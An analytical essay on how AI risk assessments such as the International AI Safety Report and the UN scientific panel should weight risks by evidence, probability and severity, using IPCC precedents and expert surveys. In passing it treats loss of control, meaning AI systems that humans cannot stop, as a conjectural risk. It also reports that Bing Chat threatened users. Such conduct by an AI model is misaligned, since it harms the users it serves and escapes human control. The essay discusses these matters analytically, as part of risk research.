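# How much attention a scientific assessment should give each AI risk: evidence, probability, severity and decision relevance

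## What is being divided, and the principles for dividing it

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts synthesise published research for policymakers without recommending policies. The best-known are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and there are now assessments of artificial intelligence too. The experts who write them have to cover harms that have little in common, such as hiring software that treats some applicants worse than others, telephone scams with cloned voices, and machines that people can no longer stop. Space is limited in the report and even more so in its summary, which is often the only part a minister will read. The experts therefore have to decide how much space to give each risk in both, and by what rule.

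### Two assessments and their mandates

Two international groups of experts now make this choice about once a year. The older group writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2025), which hosted the summit, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report and provided a secretariat. The founding document, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), called for comprehensive, up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature on the capabilities and risks of the AI systems in scope. The UK government named the IPCC as one of its models for the report.

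Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Both times the writers had full discretion over the content and refrained from recommending specific policies. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2026 edition is limited further to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias and several other topics to other bodies, which is somewhat at odds with the original wish for comprehensiveness.

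The UN General Assembly created the second group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, through a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, plus thematic briefs when they think them necessary, and they must not cover military matters. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, after an open call that drew over 2,600 applications, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The main readers are the UN's member states, which receive the annual report at a meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

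The Panel's first product, the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), came out in July 2026. Its authors do not try to cover every risk and opportunity, only "some of the most pressing ones". Pressing by what standard? A week after publication five researchers at Umeå University, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the Panel had given no transparent account of how it selected and ranked its topics. Readers therefore cannot tell, they argued, whether a topic's prominence reflects a considered judgement or merely who sits on the Panel. (They suspect the second, and think catastrophic risk got too much room.)

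The two groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other Panel members (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the Report's 2025 edition. Agreement between the two assessments on which risks matter is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

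### What attention consists of

Attention here means the space a report gives a risk, whether the risk has its own chapter, where it appears in the summary, and whether it gets follow-up work. Some of these are much scarcer than others. The report by Bengio and colleagues has a three-page executive summary for about 130 pages of chapters, and the UN Panel's has three pages for 36. An author can add two pages on voice cloning to a long chapter with little loss to other topics, but a new sentence in a three-page summary usually displaces another. Follow-up takes staff time after publication rather than pages. The UN Panel plans briefs on AI and the environment, child safety and other subjects. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that such briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so they suit a fast-moving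 question better than one that needs long deliberation.

Pages, summary space and follow-up serve different purposes, so different rules can govern them. Length depends heavily on how much there is to explain, so a large and contradictory literature takes pages to lay out even if the conclusion is modest. The summary should hold what a reader needs before making a decision. Follow-up should go to risks where learning more would be useful. A risk with a thin literature and a vast possible harm could reasonably get four pages, a prominent sentence in the summary and an annual brief, while a small, well-measured harm gets twelve pages and half a line in the summary. Page counts would then be a misleading guide to the report's priorities on both risks.

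### The principles

The first candidate principle is to give each risk space according to the published evidence about it, which can be judged by strength or by volume. Strength of evidence is how well studies and observations support a claim, whether the claim is that a risk is large or small. Volume of evidence is the number of studies, incidents or documents on a risk, regardless of their quality. Fifty small surveys add more volume than one good trial but may support a claim less well. Strength also has to be judged for each claim rather than for a risk as a whole. For instance, there is good evidence that AI-assisted scams happen but poor data on how often.

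Probability is the chance that a defined harm occurs within a stated period under stated conditions. "AI will assist in fraud" has a probability of one, because it already does. Forecasters can estimate the probability of a more specific claim, such as "AI-assisted fraud will double the losses of bank customers in a given country by 2030, with today's identity checks", and can turn out to be wrong. An assessment that weights risks by probability therefore has to define the harms first, and much of the disagreement about the numbers is probably about the definitions.

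Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, on a stated scale, such as deaths or money lost. Taken alone it favours whatever is worst to imagine, so people usually combine it with probability. Expected harm is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

If a scam has a 10% chance of costing its target £1,000 and a 1% chance of costing £10,000, each outcome contributes £100 and the expected harm is £200. The principle is attractive because it gives the rare outcome as much weight as the common one, but this also means its results can depend on a small probability that nobody has measured.

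Decision relevance is how much a report's coverage of a risk could change or improve a decision its readers face. A severe and probable harm may score low if no reader can do anything about it, or if every reader has already decided what to do. A related concept is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding rather than after. The IPCC's *Uncertainty Guidance Note AR4* applied a version of decision relevance to climate assessment when it instructed report authors to identify the key policy-relevant findings early and give more attention to the uncertainties in those. Applying the principle takes some tact in a body that may not prescribe policy, because its members must judge which decisions are coming without telling anyone how to make them.

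### Weak evidence and small risks

People often conflate strength of evidence, probability and severity, and two findings reported by the UN Panel show why they should be kept separate. On jobs, the Panel cites Danish data in which the effects of AI on employment, hours and wages are close to zero. If the measurement is sound, this is good evidence that the harm was small in Denmark over the period of the study. The Panel also reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. On engineered pandemics, the Panel reports studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed to develop and deploy a biological agent, but says that the actual extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". Here the evidence is weak and the harm would be vast. The Danish finding would therefore rank first by strength of evidence and the pandemic first by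 severity, without either ranking involving a mistake about the facts.

The confusion is most harmful in the phrase "low confidence". The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) distinguishes two measures. Confidence in a finding is expressed in words and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Uncertainty can also be expressed as a probability, based on statistics, model results or expert judgement. Low confidence therefore describes the state of knowledge about an event and does not imply that the event is unlikely. If a coin has landed heads in about half of ten thousand tosses, we can say with high confidence that its probability of heads is near one half. We might also assign one half to a bent coin that nobody has tossed, because we have no reason to favour either side, but our confidence would be low.

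Low confidence in a claim also tends to go with low confidence in its denial. If the evidence barely supports the claim that AI will help someone start a pandemic within ten years, it also barely supports the claim that AI won't, unless there is separate evidence for the latter. Suppose one credible estimate of the chance is 0.1%, another is 10%, and nobody can say which deserves more trust. The average is just over 5%, but a reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "low probability" will assume something like 0.1%.

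The wording of an assessment can show or hide how much is known about each risk. Calibrated language uses words that a published key ties to levels of confidence or ranges of probability, so that "likely" means the same thing on every page. Uniform hedging means using the same cautious wording for every risk, however much is known about it. If authors write of both jobs and pandemics that AI "may have significant effects, though more research is necessary", each sentence is defensible, but readers cannot tell a harm that researchers measured and found small from one that they have hardly been able to measure.

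### Three test risks

The principles lead to different divisions of attention even when there are only three risks to consider, such as bias, fraud and loss of control. Bias means that an AI system systematically treats some groups worse or unfairly. Fraud is the use of AI to deceive people for gain, as in voice cloning or automated scams. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

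Bias and fraud are documented risks, meaning that researchers have observed and studied their harms in real use. Loss of control, in its main form, is a conjectural risk: its main harm has not occurred, and analysts infer the risk from theory, experiments or partial precedents. The definition of loss of control above is wider than that of Bengio and colleagues, who reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores a stop command for an hour meets only the wider definition, so anyone comparing two probabilities of loss of control should check which definition each forecaster used.

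### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", which Bengio set out in the 2025 edition. Capabilities sometimes advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers have to weigh risks before a large body of evidence exists. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or mitigation may have become impossible. The UN Panel stresses the danger of waiting, because the evidence may come too late to inform the decisions it was needed for.

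Waiting for convincing evidence is safe only if researchers can gather it, and governments can then put a remedy in place, before the harm occurs. When a harm comes in many small instances, as with a biased screening tool, real people are harmed during the wait, but the early cases supply evidence and the tool can still be withdrawn. There may be no early cases to learn from when a harm arrives all at once and cannot be undone. Bengio mentions some partial solutions. Companies and governments are working on early-warning systems and on frameworks in which new evidence of risk triggers specific mitigations, and some frameworks require developers to show evidence of safety before they release a model.

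The dilemma means that an assessment that weights risks by published evidence alone will cover some of them too late, because it gives a risk space only once there is literature on it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead concentrated on the risks that remain particularly uncertain, because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. In the same edition they hope that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which is close to acting in proportion to expected harm. This is compatible with their choice of focus, since it concerns how readers should act rather than what the report should cover. But thin understanding cannot be the only criterion for selecting risks. Many imaginable disasters have no literature at all, and choosing among them requires at least a rough idea of how probable or how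 bad they are.

### Is attention a contest?

Much of the disagreement over these choices assumes that concern about one kind of risk takes attention away from another. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes the best-known statement of that view, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has effects, such as more hype and investment, that distract from present harms. The paper responds that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of the investment, and that more investment need not draw anyone away from present harms. It concedes that a very abstract framing that explicitly plays down current harms could distract from them.

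In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three preregistered online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

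Existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. In the first study, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, however, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third study, in which every participant rated all the statements instead of one at random, showed no such drop. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a handful of alarming headlines does not reduce people's concern about immediate harms, but the studies did not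 test the effect of years of such coverage.

It also has little bearing on how to divide the pages of a report. The main outcomes were ratings on separate scales, so a participant could raise one without lowering another, while authors with a page limit have to shorten one section to lengthen another. The participants also weren't ministers, editors or research funders. A later overview, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly says that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The overview also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. A survey of individuals can't settle that claim, because it is about institutions.

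In a report of fixed length, a page on one risk necessarily leaves one fewer for the others, unless the same passage is relevant to several. For example, a discussion of how developers test models before release can be relevant to both fraud and loss of control.

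## Weighting by published evidence

Under the evidence rule, a risk gets attention in proportion to what researchers have published about it. Assessors list the claims they might make about each risk, collect and judge the research on each claim, and use those judgements to decide how many pages and lines of summary the risk gets. Collecting the research is laborious but straightforward, while judging it is harder because "how much evidence" can mean the volume of the literature or its strength.

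### Counting documents

Volume is much easier to measure. An assistant can search for papers on each risk and tabulate the results within days, and a second assistant using the same search terms will produce nearly the same table. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) have already done much of the collecting for AI in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that combines a review of earlier work, a taxonomy of risks and a database they keep up to date. Anyone can use such a collection to count how many documents mention, for example, unfair discrimination and how many mention AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

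Such a count measures how often people who write about AI risks think a given risk is worth mentioning, so it is a good check for omissions. If a risk appears in half the literature but not in a draft table of contents, there should be a reason for leaving it out.

A count of the documents that mention a risk gives a paper that only lists the risk the same weight as a five-year field study, and it does not measure how many people the risk has harmed. The documents are also not independent, because people who draw up lists of risks read earlier lists. One influential article could lead thirty later documents to include a risk without any new observation. A low count is ambiguous, because the risk may be trivial, new or hard to study.

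### How the IPCC grades a claim

The IPCC has the most developed method for grading the strength of evidence claim by claim. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the guidance for its fourth report gave authors standard terms for the amount of evidence. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), separates confidence from probability and treats the amount of evidence as one consideration among several. Another is the type of evidence, which can be mechanistic understanding, theory, data, models or expert judgement, as the IPCC's 2013 report explains in a passage reproduced by GreenFacts. A risk that nobody has yet observed can therefore have some evidence behind it.

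An author team first rates the evidence for a claim as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the claim in a grid of nine cells. Confidence is lowest where evidence is limited and agreement is low, and highest where evidence is robust and agreement is high. No formula converts a cell into a level of confidence, so two competent teams might grade the same claim differently. Under the guidance, the team should therefore give a traceable account of how it reached its judgement.

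Claims about a single risk can earn different evidence grades. On chatbots and mental health, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that studies documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and that court cases allege that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. A team might rate the evidence as medium for "chatbots sometimes give harmful answers to vulnerable users" and limited for "chatbots have caused suicides".

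Mastrandrea and colleagues also advised authors to present findings of low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting them. The IPCC's method therefore lets a poorly supported finding into a report because of what is at stake, so it does not weight findings by evidence alone.

### From grades to pages

The guidance does not specify how a claim's confidence level should affect the space it gets. One option is to include only claims of at least medium confidence in the summary. Another is to give each claim points, say three for high confidence, two for medium and one for low, and divide the pages in proportion.

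Points are easy to distort, even though they look objective. Suppose a report has ten pages to cover two risks. The first risk has four claims graded high, high, medium and low, which make nine points, and the second has two claims graded low, which make two. The first risk gets just over eight pages and the second just under two. If somebody then splits each claim about the second risk into three narrower ones, all still graded low, that risk has six points and gets four pages, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

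A partial remedy is to ask the same questions of every risk, chosen before grading: whether the harm occurs, how often, how badly it affects people, and what reduces it. Even then, a well-established finding of almost no harm, such as the Danish data on jobs, could earn the top grade. An author who gives it less space because it shows so little harm is also weighing probability or severity, perhaps without noticing.

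It seems better to let the volume of published evidence guide only the length of an explanation, and the strength of that evidence only how firmly a claim is worded. Neither determines which risks belong at the top of the summary.

### The case for the rule

Evidence weighting still has advantages. It restrains speculation, even by eminent people. On a panel of forty experts, a dozen may each want to include a risk that particularly concerns them, and a rule requiring published research gives the chair a polite way to refuse. It also offers some protection against lobbying, because a company that wants a topic dropped, or a campaign group that wants one promoted, has to provide studies.

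Outsiders can also check the result by reading the studies behind a claim and disputing its grade. If the UN Panel had published a grade for each topic, it could have answered much more easily the Umeå researchers' complaint that it had not explained its choice of topics. The rule also suits the scientists on an assessment panel, who have been chosen largely for their ability to judge research. They have no special authority to say how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, and many have never made a forecast that anyone scored.

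In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors similarly argued that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites that article, argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should take charge of forming a consensus. AI research has few established ways of forming a scientific consensus, which makes the IPCC's "agreement" rating harder to apply.

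An earlier version of the *Science* article, from 2024, is more specific about the standard of proof. As quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), it says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. It also calls for research on the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. An assessment can therefore give more weight to a study that compares scammers who use AI with scammers who don't than to a study of the first group alone.

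### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues object to requiring so much evidence that governments neglect some risks and fail to collect the information that would reveal them. They cite an open letter in which members of the US Congress opposed a Californian AI bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. They also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, who said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. People have thus made similar demands for evidence about mass casualties, which are a conjectural harm, and discrimination, which is a documented one.

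They also point out that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and that in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the scientific base for climate action too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The 2024 article did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a high standard of proof, but they don't show that the standard is wrong, since an industry can use a sound argument for its own ends.

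The more useful part of the paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They argue that it is no reason to postpone process rules, because those produce the missing evidence at low cost. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

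The two sides are fairly close on this point. The 2024 article called for incident reporting and monitoring, although it gave regulators no particular role in either, and the *Science* article calls for policy that generates evidence. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what companies may build.

Including a risk in an assessment is a much smaller decision than banning a product. A government ban based on weak evidence may destroy something valuable, while a weakly supported risk takes up only a page of an assessment if it is graded honestly. A standard of proof that is right for a ban is therefore too strict for deciding what to include, and people who borrow it from the policy debate will leave out too much.

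### What the literature leaves out

Even a modest standard depends on what researchers have been able and willing to study, and access is one constraint. After Microsoft launched the chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, it sometimes threatened users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind this behaviour. More broadly, the UN Panel says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, even though private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

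Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect openly hostile statements about a group and train a model not to make them. According to Casper and colleagues, models with this training still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Assessment authors who judged bias by the studies that are easiest to run might conclude that developers had largely solved it. Unprecedented harms are even harder to measure, because a safety record can look best just before the first disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

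Funding and staffing also matter. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues add an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, in which values related to performance far outnumbered those related to ethics or users' rights. They infer that the field tends to produce evidence of benefits rather than harms. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the analysis examined the values expressed in machine-learning papers, not whether the results of studies of harm are biased.

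The largest gap in the published evidence may be geographic. The UN Panel finds that evidence on the impacts of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal work. In one example from its report, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An assessor who searched only the English-language literature on medical AI in rich countries would probably miss such a problem.

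These gaps affect the evidence on both present and future harms. Secrecy at the leading companies hides evidence about the most advanced systems, which bears on loss of control, while the concentration of research on rich countries hides everyday discrimination and error elsewhere. Giving more weight to published evidence could therefore reduce the attention both topics receive relative to whatever is easiest to study in English.

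Assessors can correct the weighting by recording, next to each grade of "limited evidence", why the evidence is limited. Researchers may have looked hard and found little, they may never have looked, or a company may have refused them access. Only the first is a reason to think the risk is small.

### Sea level in 2007 and 2021

The IPCC has already faced an important risk with too little published literature. The summary of its 2007 report had a table of projected sea-level rise by the 2090s, with ranges labelled as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In such changes, ice sheets slide into the ocean faster, which raises the sea without the ice having to melt on land first. The IPCC explained that it left out the full effects because "a basis in published literature" was lacking. Elsewhere in the same report, the IPCC (2007) noted that models of the key processes did not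 yet exist.

The IPCC's sea level projections included ice flow at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003. If the flow instead increased in line with global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. Larger values were possible, but the IPCC declined to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound for them.

The IPCC had followed the evidence rule carefully and said so, but many readers missed the qualification and mistook a gap in the literature for good news. Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had cut its projection of sea-level rise from 88 to 59 centimetres, and RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, had to explain that it had not.

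The summary also reported that about 125,000 years ago, when the polar regions were 3 to 5°C warmer than today, the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher than in the twentieth century, mainly because polar ice had retreated. This showed that ice sheets can lose that much ice, but not how fast. So there was evidence of the danger in 2007, even though there was no published basis for a 2100 figure.

By 2021 the IPCC knew more and presented what it did not know differently. *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a briefing from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative (ICCI), lists the new ranges, and RealClimate (2021) quotes the summary's sentence on the high-end case.

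| Projected rise | 2007 report (by the 2090s) | 2021 report (by 2100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-emissions scenario | 0.18–0.38 m | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Highest-emissions scenario | 0.26–0.59 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Rapid ice-sheet change | Outside the ranges, with no upper bound | Approaching 2 m not ruled out at very high emissions (5 m by 2150), low confidence |

The scenarios and base years differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the top of the main range rose by about 0.4 metres, which is a large increase for a sea wall designed to the 2007 figure.

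Part of the change came from observation. Ice sheets were losing mass four times as fast in the 2010s as in the 1990s, according to the IPCC. Researchers had also learned more about how ice sheets become unstable, though not enough to predict it. Robert Kopp, who helped write the report, told The Independent that continued warming raises the odds of crossing "thresholds that we can only poorly project".

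The rest was a change in presentation. The main range still excluded the least understood processes, but the summary now gave them a figure of their own, with a low-confidence label and a stated reason. This applied the exception for areas of major concern. An AI assessment can do the same for a risk whose size nobody can estimate well. It can keep the risk out of the main estimate, state in the same place what the estimate omits, and give the worst case that cannot be ruled out.

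### What counts of warming levels measure

The sea-level case concerns a gap in what scientists knew. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked whether climate research also concentrates on the wrong amounts of warming. They counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in the IPCC's fifth assessment and its later special reports. They then compared the counts with a published estimate of how likely each level of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

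At 700 parts per million, a level that many scenarios exceed by 2100, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% and received under 1% of the mentions. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a 2022 follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, extended the analysis back to the first IPCC report. In the first four assessments, about half the mentions were of temperatures above 2°C, compared with only 14% in the sixth.

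Their main explanation is political. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set goals of 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C, and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Leaving that report out lowers the share of mentions in the sixth assessment that refer to 1.5°C only from 49% to 45%. The amount published on a topic can therefore depend on what readers ask about as well as on the size of the danger, and an assessment that weights risks by publication volume will have the same emphasis.

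The size of the mismatch depends on the emissions one expects. Jehn and colleagues found that mentions and probabilities overlapped at around 450 parts per million, or around 550 if the special report on 1.5°C is excluded. They describe 550 as the level the world would reach if governments carried out their stated policies. The mismatch is therefore much smaller for someone who expects governments to do so than for someone who expects 700 parts per million.

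The counting method has weaknesses too, since it can both overstate and understate coverage of extreme warming. One mention of 8°C referred to the temperature that salmon prefer. In the follow-up, Jehn and colleagues checked samples and found that only 10–40% of mentions above 4°C referred to a change in global temperature, against 70–90% at lower levels, so extreme warming gets even less coverage than the raw count suggests. But a critic commenting on the team's online post pointed out that studies of climate impacts often use a scenario called RCP8.5, which implies about 4.3°C of warming. A paper can discuss that scenario at length without writing "4 °C", and the count would miss it.

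The authors replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the shift in temperatures was far larger. That answers the suggestion that counting scenarios would reverse the trend, but not the critic's main point that research on high warming was plentiful all along. Another commenter proposed excluding sentences that merely state the Paris goals, which would be a fair test. The counts are good evidence that the IPCC writes more about the temperatures governments have chosen as targets, but weaker evidence that scientists have neglected the higher ones.

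Emphasis can also shift between a report and its summary. An opinion column in The Spectator Australia quotes a 2026 study by Galiani and colleagues, which found that the IPCC's public summaries lean towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, mainly by stressing the higher figures within reported ranges. This is compatible with the results of Jehn and colleagues, because a report can focus on 1.5°C while its summary emphasises the worst effects expected at that temperature. An audit that counts mentions in an AI assessment should therefore count the chapters and the summary separately, and include a manual check of a sample for false matches.

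## Weighting by probability

Under the probability rule, a report gives more attention to likelier harms. The rule can cover risks that hardly anyone has studied, because people can still estimate how likely those risks are. Experts disagree about whether such estimates are worth anything.

### From a risk to a number

To estimate the probability of "loss of control", assessors first have to define the event, a severity threshold, a date, and what they assume governments and companies will do in the meantime. They also have to make sure that the question forecasters answer is the one the report later quotes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out a mistake of this kind. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later pick each scenario of AI progress, but the institute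 had presented their answers as the scenarios' probabilities.

For frequent harms, assessors can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Without one, they have to ask people, usually either domain experts or "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics. Which experts they ask also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, or because concerned people are more likely to learn about it.

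The assessors then combine the forecasters' estimates. If nine forecasters say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But anyone who trusts all ten forecasters equally needs the mean to calculate expected harm, so careful assessors report both the median and the mean.

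A scientific assessment should report the spread of expert forecasts as well as the median, because the median alone doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

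### Harms that already occur

If risks are ranked by the probability that they will harm somebody by 2030, bias and fraud tie at 100%, because both already harm people, and any serious loss of control ranks below them. The ranking then only repeats the distinction between documented and conjectural risks, and can't separate one documented risk from another.

Assessors can avoid this by fixing a severity threshold, but the threshold then largely determines the result. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that reported losses would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Under that forecast, the probability of "serious cybercrime" is close to 100% if "serious" means losses above $20 billion, about 50% if it means losses above $70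 billion, and 25% if it means losses above $93 billion.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare AI risks by probability. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from the MIT repository's taxonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

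For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description brief and concedes that experts may have imagined different policies.

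Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
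| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics tie for first on mean severity but rank fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe.

With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None exceeded 12%. These figures therefore do little to rank the risks, since a report that divided its pages in proportion to them would give no risk more than about two and a half times the space of any other.

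The format may have produced some of this flatness. Someone spreading 100 points over five boxes can easily put a few in the last one, but would need to enter a hundredth of a point to express a chance of one in ten thousand. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of other rare events.

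The definition of "catastrophic" also matters, because an outcome had to meet only one of ten standards: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or extreme harm in any of eight other areas. For privacy, the standard was a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the standards may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because experts gave one set of figures for all ten areas together, nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to deaths. Yet a minister who reads "a one-in-five chance of catastrophe" will probably think of deaths.

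The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. It raised the figure to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year and would have had a probability of one from the start. "Severe" financial losses still end at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level.

Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the individual risks to get the overall chance of catastrophe, because that chance depends on how the risks are correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if they were independent, but 10% if the same events caused all 18. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated, and they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

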